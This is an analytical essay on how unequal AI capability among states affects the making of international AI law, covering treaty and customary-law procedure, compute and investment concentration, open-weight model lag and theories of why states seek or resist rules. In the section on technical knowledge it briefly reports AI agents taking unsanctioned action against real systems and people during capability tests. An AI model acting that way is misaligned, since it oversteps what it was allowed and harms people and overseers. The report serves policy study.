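# Unequal access to technology and the making of international law on AI

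## How international rules are made and where AI capability lies

International law on artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules that states accept, or may come to accept, about how they and the companies on their territory develop and use AI systems. Nearly two hundred states could help make those rules, but only a few have the most advanced AI. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so these two countries are currently the leading states. Every other state, including Japan and Germany as well as Chad, lacks a leading role in building frontier AI, however widely its people use AI.

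Countries that don't develop frontier AI models are still exposed to the harms those models can cause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of children. Developers determine whether a model can produce these images when they choose its training data and tune it for safety, but the images can appear in any country the model reaches. The government there then has to deal with the effects of a decision that a developer made under another country's law.

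### How states make law for one another

States have no legislature above them, so a rule usually needs the consent of the states it obliges.

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Governments negotiate, adopt and sign a text, then commit their states to it by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. So even if 150 states ratified a strict treaty on frontier AI, it would not bind the United States or China unless they joined. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped to negotiate it, and Schwab and colleagues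 note that none of them was African.

Customary law forms without a treaty, when states behave consistently because they believe the law requires it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". A customary rule binds every state except, on the usual view, one that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Custom is poorly suited to new technology because practice takes time to build up, and a state without the technology has little practice to show beyond its statements and votes. In a 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the Court held that custom can form within a short period, provided that the practice includes that of states whose interests the rule specially affects. Lawyers still disagree about whether these are only the states that hold a technology or also those it may harm, and for AI the two readings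 produce very different lists of states.

Soft law consists of declarations, principles and guidelines that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. It can still matter, because legislators copy it and later treaties borrow its wording. Most international texts on AI are soft law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted this reliance on soft law, arguing that negotiating and ratifying treaties would be too slow for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Companies and campaign groups often help to write these texts, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments still set the agenda and decide the outcome. Governments can also refuse soft law as easily as a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse a declaration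 that 60 countries signed at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A single state's power to block an international rule depends on the procedure used to make it. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state formally objects, so each participant holds a veto. The UN uses this rule in its talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after activation. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and a majority can pass a resolution, but with few exceptions these resolutions are recommendations. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. The UN Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China each have a veto.

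States that want rules must therefore choose between consensus and voting. Consensus keeps the leading states involved but lets any one of them block or weaken the text. If the text is adopted by vote instead, the leading states can ignore it.

### Where a state needs technical knowledge

Consent supposes that a government knows what it is consenting to. Technical knowledge enters at five stages.

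1. Noticing a problem. Some dangers do not show in ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests; Schwab and colleagues put the count at nineteen events across ten test runs. A state that runs no such tests learns of these events when somebody chooses to publish them.
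2. Forming a position. Officials have to work out what a proposed rule would do to their own country. A limit on releasing powerful models openly, for example, might protect a state's banks from hackers and also deprive its universities of the only advanced models they can afford.
3. Drafting. Somebody has to turn a worry into a definition. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models whose developers used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. A negotiator who cannot judge whether that number is too high, or how soon it will go out of date, must take another delegation's word for it.
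4. Carrying out the rule at home. A regulator has to read a developer's risk assessment and tell a good one from a bad one.
5. Checking others. This is probably the hardest stage, because outsiders see less than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems.

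A state that lacks some of this knowledge can get it from allies, companies, campaigners or international panels of scientists, though some of these sources have interests of their own.

### Where the compute, the models and the money are

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. The latest national shares of compute come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from customs records and data on domestic chip production. The model counts and investment figures below come from Stanford HAI.

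| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18%, all other countries together |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |
| All recorded AI models to the end of 2025 | 1,618 | 849 | Europe and Central Asia 666; South Asia 21; Latin America and the Caribbean 2 |
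| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United Kingdom $5.9 billion; world total $344.7 billion |

The rows are not fully independent, because Stanford HAI takes its model counts from Epoch AI. An older Epoch AI dataset, built from individual computing clusters, shows a similar distribution of compute, with about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that this dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the agreement provides limited reassurance.

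Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chips can be used from other countries. A ministry in Nairobi can rent computing power in Virginia, for example, but the provider and the US government can change the terms.

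The model counts are imperfect. Epoch AI's staff pick "notable" models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and citations. The broader count omits some kinds of models entirely, including small models for African languages, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Even so, no plausible correction would raise the count for Latin America and the Caribbean from 2 to 800. Model development is also concentrated in companies. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI alone released 19.

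The gap between the two leading states looks widest in investment, but the figures there are also the most misleading because they leave out state money. The United States drew about 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, some 23 times as much as China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The true ratio is therefore smaller, though nobody outside China seems able to say by how much.

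Very few firms work at each step of the chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, but it does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI calls it a single point of dependency. The high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Power over AI therefore does not lie wholly with the United States and China. Nobody builds much frontier AI without Taiwan and South Korea, even though those two build little or none themselves.

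This dependency affects China most. China is one of the two leading states in AI, but its position depends partly on hardware that the United States is trying to deny it. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, but the range is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

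These shares can change quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country's share would shrink quickly if it stopped buying, and a late buyer with enough money could increase its share faster than in older heavy industries.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such models are the main reason figures on compute and investment overstate the gap between the leading states and other states. A state that could never afford to train a frontier system can use a nearly equivalent one a few months later.

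Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on who measures the gap and which skills they test. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, according to a combined index of many tests that Epoch AI published in May. On cyber skills alone, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Two governments have also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed it about eight months behind the frontier overall. AISI placed it five months behind on a set of narrow cyber tasks, and found that the open-weight lag on such tasks had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025.

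In July 2026 a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked above a recent Anthropic flagship on a public leaderboard, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. That was probably too strong, since Epoch AI's cyber figure is three months newer and still shows a clear lag. Taken together, the evidence suggests a gap of four to eight months, depending on the skill. If negotiators spend three years on a treaty about today's most capable models, models with the same capabilities will be free to download long before they finish.

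The delay is also too short to confine dangerous capabilities to a few actors. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A government that adopts one gains independence from American cloud providers, but it still relies on a foreign developer for the next version.

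### Building, running, evaluating and regulating

A state said to "lack AI" may lack the ability to build frontier AI, to run it, to evaluate it or to regulate it. States have some of these abilities without the others more often than one might expect.

Building frontier models is the rarest capability. Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are serious developers of general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold according to estimates available in July 2026.

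Running AI takes electricity, internet connections, skilled people and either local chips or a cloud account. Many wealthy states that don't build frontier models use AI more widely than those that do. Stanford HAI puts adoption of generative AI at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, against 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. In much of the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean where most people live, many people lack internet access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures that put access at 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa, against 67% worldwide. An open-weight model is of limited use to a clinic without an internet connection or a computer able to run it.

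Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do and how it fails. This requires expert staff, a moderate amount of compute and, for closed models, the developer's cooperation. A state can do it without a domestic frontier developer. The United Kingdom produced only one notable model in 2025, yet AISI tests the world's leading systems and publishes results that other governments use. Few states have anything similar, and in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds.

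Regulating requires legal authority over someone and officials able to use it. None of the twenty jurisdictions in that study has a frontier developer. All are middle powers under the study's definition, which means that their market, regional influence or regulatory weight gives them some leverage over how companies deploy AI. Scholars dispute the term, and many reserve it for richer states. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas that the study covers, which are risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated.

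The European Union is the test case for regulating AI built abroad, because its AI Act places duties on foreign developers who want to sell there. Whether those duties change models elsewhere is in dispute. Sceptics in the literature that Schwab and colleagues review argue that a company can train one model for the whole world and write more paperwork for its European customers. Others reply that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures inside the model itself, and that keeping a separate model for each market costs too much. The second argument seems stronger for the most expensive models, but the Act's implementation has run into repeated delays, and the dispute will not be settled while the duties go unenforced.

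A country's wealth does not predict how ambitiously it tries to regulate AI. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample, though their drafts can reflect a shortage of expertise. Okolo and Raji criticise one Nigerian bill for requiring risk assessments without sorting risks into levels, and for lacking the technical specifications needed to make its principles workable. The United States, by contrast, builds most frontier AI and can evaluate it, but its federal government moved towards deregulation in 2025.

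The distinction affects which remedies would help. Cheaper chips do not help a ministry that has no one to read a safety report, and training diplomats does not give their country influence over a company in San Francisco. Some obstacles to rules are epistemic barriers, which come from not knowing enough to see, judge or describe the problem. Others are political barriers, which come from states wanting different outcomes and can obstruct a well-informed government just as much.

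### The question and four answers

Does this inequality prevent international rules on AI, help them along, or mainly change who writes them?

One view is that states without technical expertise do not see the need for rules, so they never press for them. Another is that states fail to agree because those that are ahead want to protect their advantage, while those that are behind want to catch up. A more hopeful view is that having only a few leading states makes agreement easier, since two governments can make and enforce an agreement that two hundred could not. Critics of this view answer that rules work only if all states help make them, because a government that had no part in making a rule has little reason to carry it out.

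## The view that states without know-how do not see the need for rules

Officials learn about a technology largely from people who build it, test it or repair the damage it does. A government with few such people to learn from may miss harms that a better-equipped one would notice, and so have no reason to ask for rules against them. This would explain why a state with much to lose from AI might still stay silent, even if every government acts in good faith on the losses it can see. It would also mean that training and published science could do a lot of good.

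### From missing experts to missing demands

The argument begins with the supply of specialists. Companies that build frontier AI employ engineers who know how models fail, and some of those engineers later advise governments or work for them. Public testing bodies such as the UK's AISI also train specialists. A country with neither such companies nor such a body has little to keep its own specialists at home, so its ministries have few people to ask for advice. Foreign research fills only part of the gap. As Lim observes in *Technology and International Law*, the concerns a technology raises are discussed mainly in the context of the developed societies that produced it. A laboratory in London, for example, has little reason to check what medical advice a chatbot gives in Hausa.

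Officials with few specialists to advise them notice AI harms late or blame something else, because the damage seldom shows that AI was involved. A bank whose software is attacked with code written by a model sees what looks like an ordinary break-in, and police record a scam that used a relative's cloned voice simply as fraud. Investigators have to know that such uses exist before they can look for traces of them, and a rise in fraud has many other possible causes.

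Officials who misattribute harms also cannot add them up. Let *L* be the yearly cost of AI-related harm to a country, *p* the share of that cost a proposed rule would prevent, and *c* the yearly cost of the rule, including the value of any useful AI the country gives up. The country gains from the rule if *pL* − *c* is positive. Suppose the harm costs $100 million a year, and the rule would prevent 60% of it and cost $30 million. The country would gain $30 million a year. But if officials recognise only a quarter of the harm, they expect the rule to save only $15 million, and so to leave the country $15 million a year worse off.

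A government that sees little need for AI rules may leave AI off its diplomatic agenda because it has debt, drought and border disputes to raise. Or it may attend the talks because its neighbours do, and send a generalist who cannot tell whether the compute threshold in a draft covers the AI systems used in their country. Such a delegate can accept the text, follow an ally or object without giving a technical reason, but none of these responses puts much pressure on the drafters to change it.

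The errors also reinforce one another. A ministry that records no losses cannot justify hiring specialists, and without specialists it continues to record none. Outsiders cannot distinguish it from a ministry that studied the matter carefully and found little to worry about.

Officials can learn about a danger in general terms from an ally or from AISI's test results. These sources do not give them *L*, because no foreign institute counts the losses of Zambian banks. Software may help officials negotiate. *High-Tech International Law* argues that readily available AI tools could be important equalisers for less powerful states, although more advanced tools would probably widen the gap. However, a delegate who uses a chatbot to interpret a clause regulating such products is relying on a company with an interest in the answer.

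### What legal scholars have said about ignorance and law

Legal scholars have worried about ill-informed lawmaking for decades. In *A View from 40,000 Feet*, Picker (2001) warned that governments may conclude treaties too late to matter, or too early to manage the technology properly. Picker adds that inaccurate information can make a treaty irrelevant or damaging from the start, and that governments take a risk when they depend on industry for technical data. The warning covers policymakers everywhere, including those in the US, which led in much of the technology. Picker's extended example is national security export controls, which the US Senate was then debating.

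To help assess whether a technology needs new law, Crootof and Ard (2021) distinguish three kinds of legal uncertainty in *Structuring Techlaw*. Application uncertainty arises when it is unclear whether an existing rule covers the technology. Normative uncertainty arises when the rule plainly covers it but may produce the wrong result. Institutional uncertainty concerns which body should decide. A government can be confident about one of these and unsure about another.

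Crootof accepts that most of the laws of war apply to most new technologies most of the time. But in a passage quoted in Shereshevsky's *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022), Crootof argues that some features of autonomous weapons require lawyers to "explicitly revise rules or create entirely new ones". To reach that conclusion, someone has to know both what the old rule assumed about human decisions and what the weapon's software does. A foreign ministry might have a lawyer who knows the rule but no engineer to explain the software.

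Crootof and another lawyer, Sean Watts, have also studied past arms control to find out why some of it succeeded. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, summarises the six criteria that Watts uses to judge whether a weapon can be regulated successfully: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. The list omits the expertise of governments, but this proves little because it describes weapons, not the states that negotiate about them. However, Watts also finds that weapons which promise dominance have historically been hard to regulate, and better-informed diplomats would not change that.

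Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) comes closest to the epistemic argument, though it deals with ignorance about AI's future, which everyone shares. Maas rejects "epistemic and political pessimism", the belief that this future is too speculative, or too inevitable, for anyone to make meaningful decisions about it now. In a summary of the doctoral dissertation behind the book, he writes that constant change in what AI can do puts pressure on older treaties and leaves it unclear when and why new ones are necessary. If specialists in AI law find this hard to judge, a small ministry is unlikely to find it easier.

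The book is less useful on how knowledge differs between actors. Chesterman (2026) reviews it in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, counting more than 400 uses of "we" and objecting that the word obscures the differences between states, international institutions and companies. Chesterman is mainly concerned with power, but the objection applies to knowledge too. Picker, Crootof and Maas make a good case that poor information produces bad or badly timed law. The further claim that poorly informed states do not ask for law at all is still only an inference from their work.

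### Three levels at which estimates diverge

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives a more exact account of what governments do not know. It treats states as pursuing their interests with limited information. Rabitz uses "uncertainty" for doubt about the problem itself, whereas many scholars of international relations use it for doubt about what other states want. Doubt about the problem prevents a government from working out what it would gain or lose under each option.

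Scientific uncertainty concerns cause and effect, including risks. With AI, governments might disagree about whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon or only provides information already available in a good library. They can disagree even after reading the same test results, because they start from different ideas of how the world works. Rabitz compares this to monetary policy, where governments have tried to coordinate while relying on different models of the world economy.

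Technical uncertainty is about how to make something work. For instance, it is unclear how well developers can stop an open-weight model from giving dangerous help once users can retrain it. A government that thinks such safeguards work will think a rule requiring them is worthwhile, while another may fully agree about the danger but expect the rule to achieve nothing.

Economic uncertainty is about whether the technology will be profitable. Finance ministries cannot check their forecasts for years, but those forecasts shape how they view restrictions. A ministry that expects a large domestic AI industry sees every restriction as expensive, while one that expects to import all its AI sees mainly the technology's harms.

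In the calculation above, scientific uncertainty mostly affects *L*, technical uncertainty affects *p*, and economic uncertainty affects *c*. Small disagreements about each can add up to a large one. Suppose one government estimates the harm at $100 million, the share prevented at 60% and the cost at $30 million. It expects a net gain of $30 million. Its neighbour faces identical conditions but estimates $70 million, 50% and $40 million, so it expects a net loss of $5 million and votes the other way.

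Rabitz allows that some states hold information that others lack, so the theory is compatible with the epistemic argument. But Rabitz's theory predicts that ignorance makes some governments' estimates too high and others too low, whereas the epistemic argument holds only if the estimates of states without know-how are mostly too low. Having the technology does not guarantee a good estimate either. Countries with reactors were wrong about both the economics and the engineering of nuclear power. Early promoters expected electricity "too cheap to meter", and one early proposal for nuclear waste was to launch it into the Sun.

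Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for particular purposes, is Rabitz's main case of a technology still in its uncertain phase. Those involved struggle to define it and to distinguish it from older genetic engineering, and its commercial value may be vast but remains abstract. Rabitz argues that this uncertainty keeps governments from forming precise preferences tied to their core interests, and that international rules are limited as a result. For example, the World Health Organization has only non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and the states in the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed synthetic biology without setting any rules for it.

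The talks on synthetic biology support the epistemic argument only in part. States with little capacity in the field asked for a share of the technology and its benefits, or for protection against risks from abroad, while the United States, which has plenty of capacity, avoided international rules that might burden its industry. Rabitz attributes the weak outcome to unequal capacity as well as to uncertainty, and expects both to fade as a technology matures. The case therefore cannot show how much ignorance alone would have mattered, but it does show that governments can know roughly what they want from a technology without understanding its details.

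### When the information is secret

Expertise is of limited use to a government that cannot examine the technology it wants to regulate. Shereshevsky studies this problem in the law of armed conflict, where states keep secret much of what their new weapons do.

Shereshevsky thinks new treaties on military technology are very unlikely, mainly because states have unequal access to it and so want different things. Governments and other bodies therefore turn to informal law-making. They publish interpretations of older treaties, write military manuals, and argue about what customary law already requires. For example, a group of experts wrote the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has published a position on autonomous weapons.

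States with little technology can take part in informal law-making without a treaty conference or ratification, but they still need facts. To argue that custom forbids a certain use of a weapon, a lawyer needs evidence of how states use it. If an army does not reveal whether a person approved each target, other states cannot tell what practice to accept or protest against. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a state that did not protest may not have known about the practice. Shereshevsky adds that fast development, and doubt about how armies will use a technology, leave governments less sure of their own interests than they are in other disputes about the laws of war.

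Secrecy requires different remedies from a shortage of experts. Training diplomats does not give them access to another country's classified files. Disclosure or inspection might, but the states that hold the secrets have to agree to either. In the case of AI, the leading developers also keep commercial secrets.

Secrecy also harms the states that practise it. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) considers why governments seldom restrict a weapon before anyone has it, and says that states' inability to foresee the harm is only part of the reason. It argues that states keep a technology secret to stop it spreading, but that secrecy also makes it harder for them to judge who is ahead. By the time a leading state learns that others are close behind, the technology is usually already emerging. A state can therefore see the danger clearly and still miss the moment when a rule would have been easiest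 to make.

### Fear without understanding

A government can fear a technology it does not understand. If officials in the earlier example estimated the harm at $300 million instead of $100 million, they would expect to gain $150 million a year from the rule and would press for it harder than a well-informed government would.

The debate on autonomous weapons seems to support this. Shereshevsky cites a 2020 survey by Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that supports a ban, in which most states emphasised the dangers of these weapons and only a minority discussed possible benefits. Few of those states could have built such a weapon. Shereshevsky also cites research on how fear biases the regulation of new technology. However, the survey could only include states that had stated a position, and the epistemic argument is mostly about states that had not.

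Evidence from trade in technology supports the same conclusion. *Anticipating the Storm* (Safrin, 2015) compares three decades of patents for mobile phones and for agricultural biotechnology. Safrin calls a technology "big-tent" when many countries take part in inventing it, selling it and enjoying its benefits, and "small-tent" when few do. A small-tent technology is more likely to cause international conflict, and the patent comparison suggests that countries accept a technology more readily when its inventors are widely spread. If exclusion led mainly to ignorance and silence, one would expect little conflict over technologies that few countries develop.

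But excluded states may have had reasons other than fear. A country that did not invent genetically modified crops might have wanted to protect its farmers from imports, or might have weighed the risks correctly. Rabitz reports that governments with weak agricultural biotechnology sectors tend to prefer precautionary rules, which is at least as consistent with self-interest as with fear.

Supporters of the epistemic argument can also reply that fear is selective. Films have helped people picture an armed robot, but not a 4% rise in invoice fraud or medical advice that is slightly worse in one language than in another. A government that knows little about AI may therefore overestimate dramatic harms and underestimate dull ones. This reply seems sound only if the dull harms are large, and nobody has measured them for most countries.

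The history of the crossbow also suggests that fear can lead governments to seek a rule but is not enough to make the rule last. According to Watts, whom Shereshevsky cites, political fears about the crossbow's power to upset the social order lay behind resistance to it, and attempts to ban it failed because it worked so well. The rulers who feared the crossbow presumably understood it, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of ignorance.

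### Governments that depend on their companies

The epistemic argument rests on a division between states with know-how and states without it. For frontier AI, the division may instead be between a few companies and all governments, including those of the leading states. Chesterman writes that frontier companies increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise on which governance depends. A few of them decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Officials in Washington may then learn about a dangerous capability when a company tells them, much as officials in Nairobi do.

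Recent events give this view some support. In mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that worries about cybersecurity were making governments less reluctant to set firm limits on AI, after Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The release behind this apparent shift came from a company in the country that already had the most AI expertise.

Even so, the US and Kenyan governments are in very different positions. As Chesterman also stresses, states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. The US government can summon an executive, pass a disclosure law or hire a company's former engineers, and it has a testing centre, CAISI. Kenya's government can do little more than ask companies for information. The objection is right that leading governments have serious gaps in their knowledge, but they have far better means of closing them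 if they choose to.

AI companies pose a harder problem for the epistemic argument. They know more about frontier AI than anyone, so if knowledge led to demand for rules, they should be the strongest supporters. Chesterman finds that they have increasingly accepted the need for some regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. This is unsurprising, since they would bear much of the cost, but it shows that a well-informed party can see the need for a rule and still resist it. Similarly, Chesterman notes that collective action on climate change remains difficult even though scientists largely agree about the problem.

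### The veil of uncertainty

A well-known argument holds that ignorance can also help states to agree. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed it in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People choosing a general rule that will last a long time cannot know how it will affect them, so they have a selfish reason to pick one that would be tolerable whatever position they end up in. Brennan and Buchanan called this uncertainty a veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls asks people to imagine not knowing who they are, whereas here people really do not know how they will fare.

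The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements, arguing that negotiators find fair terms more easily when they cannot tell how an arrangement will affect them. Suppose, for example, that under a rule on dangerous AI, each state that would otherwise suffer harm gains 8 and each state that develops the technology loses 3. If every state knows its role, the developers refuse. But if each state thinks it equally likely to end up in either role, it expects to gain 2.5 (half of 8 minus half of 3), and all of them accept.

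AI fits this only loosely, because the United States and China know that they develop frontier AI, and Chad knows that it does not. It is less clear who will be harmed. A leading state depends heavily on software that AI can attack, and open-weight models make new capabilities available to anyone within months. Its government might reasonably wonder whether it will be the victim of something its own companies pioneered. That uncertainty may be enough to make a rule on cyberattacks easier to agree on than one on sharing profits.

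Most scholars who study cooperation as Rabitz does nevertheless think that uncertainty does harm. Carsten Helm, whom Rabitz cites, examined the veil of uncertainty in the case of acid rain, which crosses borders. Helm argued that uncertainty made conflicting preferences worse because it gave states a pretext for refusing to cooperate. A polluting state that expected to lose from a rule could call for more research instead of admitting its motive.

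The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. States that accept that a harm is real but do not know who will suffer it have a reason to insure one another. If the harm itself is still in doubt, states that do not want rules have an excuse to refuse them. AI raises both kinds of doubt, and which one dominates probably varies from one danger to the next. In any case, uncertainty about who will suffer can only help governments that have joined the negotiations, because a government that sees no danger has nothing to insure against.

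### Telling two kinds of ignorance apart

The view that states without know-how do not see the need for rules is easily confused with the weaker claim that they do not know which rules they need. A health minister may be certain that medical chatbots need oversight but not know whether to license the developer, test the model or make the hospital liable. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* treats the complexity of finding the right response as a separate difficulty from building consensus for action. A state that sees the need for rules but does not know which ones to adopt is still at a disadvantage. *The Politics of Inevitability*, an essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute, argues that a state short of capacity ends up asking which bloc's approach to align with, as if it could only choose among existing options.

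The two kinds of ignorance should produce different behaviour, and so should a political barrier.

| What to look for | Does not see the need | Sees the need, but not which rule | Wants a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in talks | Few, and little about danger | Names dangers and asks for action | Disputes the danger, or calls existing law sufficient |
| Work on the text | Accepts what others wrote | Backs a broad ban or an ally's draft, with few definitions | Proposes exact changes that narrow the duty |
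| After evidence of harm at home | Begins to ask for a rule | Asks more urgently for much the same thing | Changes little |
| After technical help with drafting | Changes little | Proposes definitions and amendments | Objects more skilfully |

By this test, the cases above favour the weaker claim. States with little capacity in synthetic biology named risks and made demands, and most states in the survey on autonomous weapons stressed the danger. The Nigerian AI bill that Okolo and Raji criticise also fits, since its drafters plainly wanted to regulate AI but lacked the technical specifications to do it. But all of these governments had already spoken or drafted something, so their cases could hardly have supported the stronger claim.

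A state's absence from international texts on AI is weak evidence that it sees no need for rules. Selective groups such as the G7 and the OECD wrote several of the leading texts, and a state cannot show its interest by joining a group that did not invite it. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI Advisory Body when it drafted its 2024 report, cites the body's estimate that a hundred states were party to none of the seven most important AI initiatives. Only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, were party to all of them.

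Changes over time would provide better evidence. If the epistemic argument is right, officials should start asking for rules only after they hire specialists or receive a study of local harm. If they are concerned before the specialists arrive, they saw the need without them. Comparing states with similar interests but different know-how would also help. A comparison of two AI importers with similar economies, only one of which has a testing body, would be more informative than a comparison of Chad with the United States, which differ in almost everything. A researcher could also brief a random half of a group of willing delegations on local harms, give the other half drafting help, and compare their subsequent proposals.

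The silent states would still be the hardest to classify. A mission of three diplomats that covers every UN body in Geneva may skip a meeting on AI because nobody at home sees a problem, or because the meeting clashes with one on food aid. Attendance lists do not show which reason applies, but interviews with the diplomats or the instructions from their capitals might.

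## The view that unequal stakes prevent agreement

Governments that understood AI perfectly could still fail to agree on rules for it. A state whose companies build frontier AI receives profits, tax revenue and military advantages, and it weighs any limit against them. A state outside the frontier gets fewer of these benefits but still has to deal with fraud and cyberattacks, so it mainly sees the harm a limit would prevent. On this view, the two groups want increasingly different rules as capability concentrates in fewer states.

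### How capacity shapes preferences

Rabitz gives a detailed version of this argument, in which a state's technological capacity largely explains which international rules it wants. He defines this capacity as the state's ability to create costs and benefits through technologies under its jurisdiction or control. It includes expert knowledge and property rights as well as equipment such as data centres.

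Some technologies cause externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the party that causes them. Suppose an American company sells a voice-cloning tool, and criminals use it to defraud pensioners in Ghana. The United States earns revenue from the tool without bearing these losses. States with high capacity tend to prefer rules that let them keep passing such costs abroad, while states with low capacity want rules that reduce them.

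Other technologies can supply a global public good, which benefits countries whether or not they helped to pay for it. Rabitz's example is satellites that observe the Earth and help countries prepare for natural disasters. A satellite's owner pays for it but receives only part of the benefit, so it has reason to resist a duty to supply the service. States without satellites have reason to demand such a duty. An equivalent for AI might be a duty to test every new model in a hundred languages and publish the results. A state that holds the technology therefore has reason to resist rules that require it to help others, as well as rules that stop it from harming them.

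Rabitz finds the same pattern in several fields. States with strong cyberwarfare capabilities are less willing than states without them to accept international controls on such capabilities. Spacefaring states want rules that let them keep the commercial benefits of space, while other states want a share. Governments with strong agricultural biotechnology industries want rules that do not interfere with exports of genetically modified food, whereas those with weak industries favour precaution.

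These are broad patterns, and capacity may not cause them. Public hostility to modified crops, for instance, could both make a government cautious and keep its biotechnology industry small.

Rabitz expects the concentration of AI research in a few places to push states' preferences apart, but the evidence on AI so far is mixed. The American refusal to endorse the Paris declaration fits the theory, but the British refusal and China's signature do not. Soft law is also a weak test of the theory, because states give up little by endorsing it. Widespread use of AI also makes it harder to divide states into those that have the technology and those that don't. Singapore builds no frontier AI, but most of its people use generative AI, so a strict limit on new models could do it considerable harm.

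### Ten states and one system

Suppose that one of ten states can deploy an AI system that raises its own welfare by 10 and lowers that of each of the other nine by 1.5. The nine would lose 13.5 between them, so a ban would raise the total welfare of the ten by 3.5. But the state with the system would give up 10 and get nothing in return, so it refuses the ban.

The nine could offer the builder a side payment, which is compensation for accepting an agreement it would otherwise reject. Each of them would have to pay at least 1.11 to make up for the builder's loss of 10. Since each of them loses 1.5 from the system, they would all be better off with any payment between those two figures.

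The deal depends on the nine knowing how much they lose from the system. If they believe that they lose only 0.5 each, they will offer at most 4.5 between them, and the builder will turn them down. Even underestimating their losses by slightly more than a quarter would make the deal fail. The builder could try to correct them, but they would have reason to distrust its warning, because it can charge more if they are more afraid. Conflicting interests therefore make it harder to correct the ignorance that blocks the deal.

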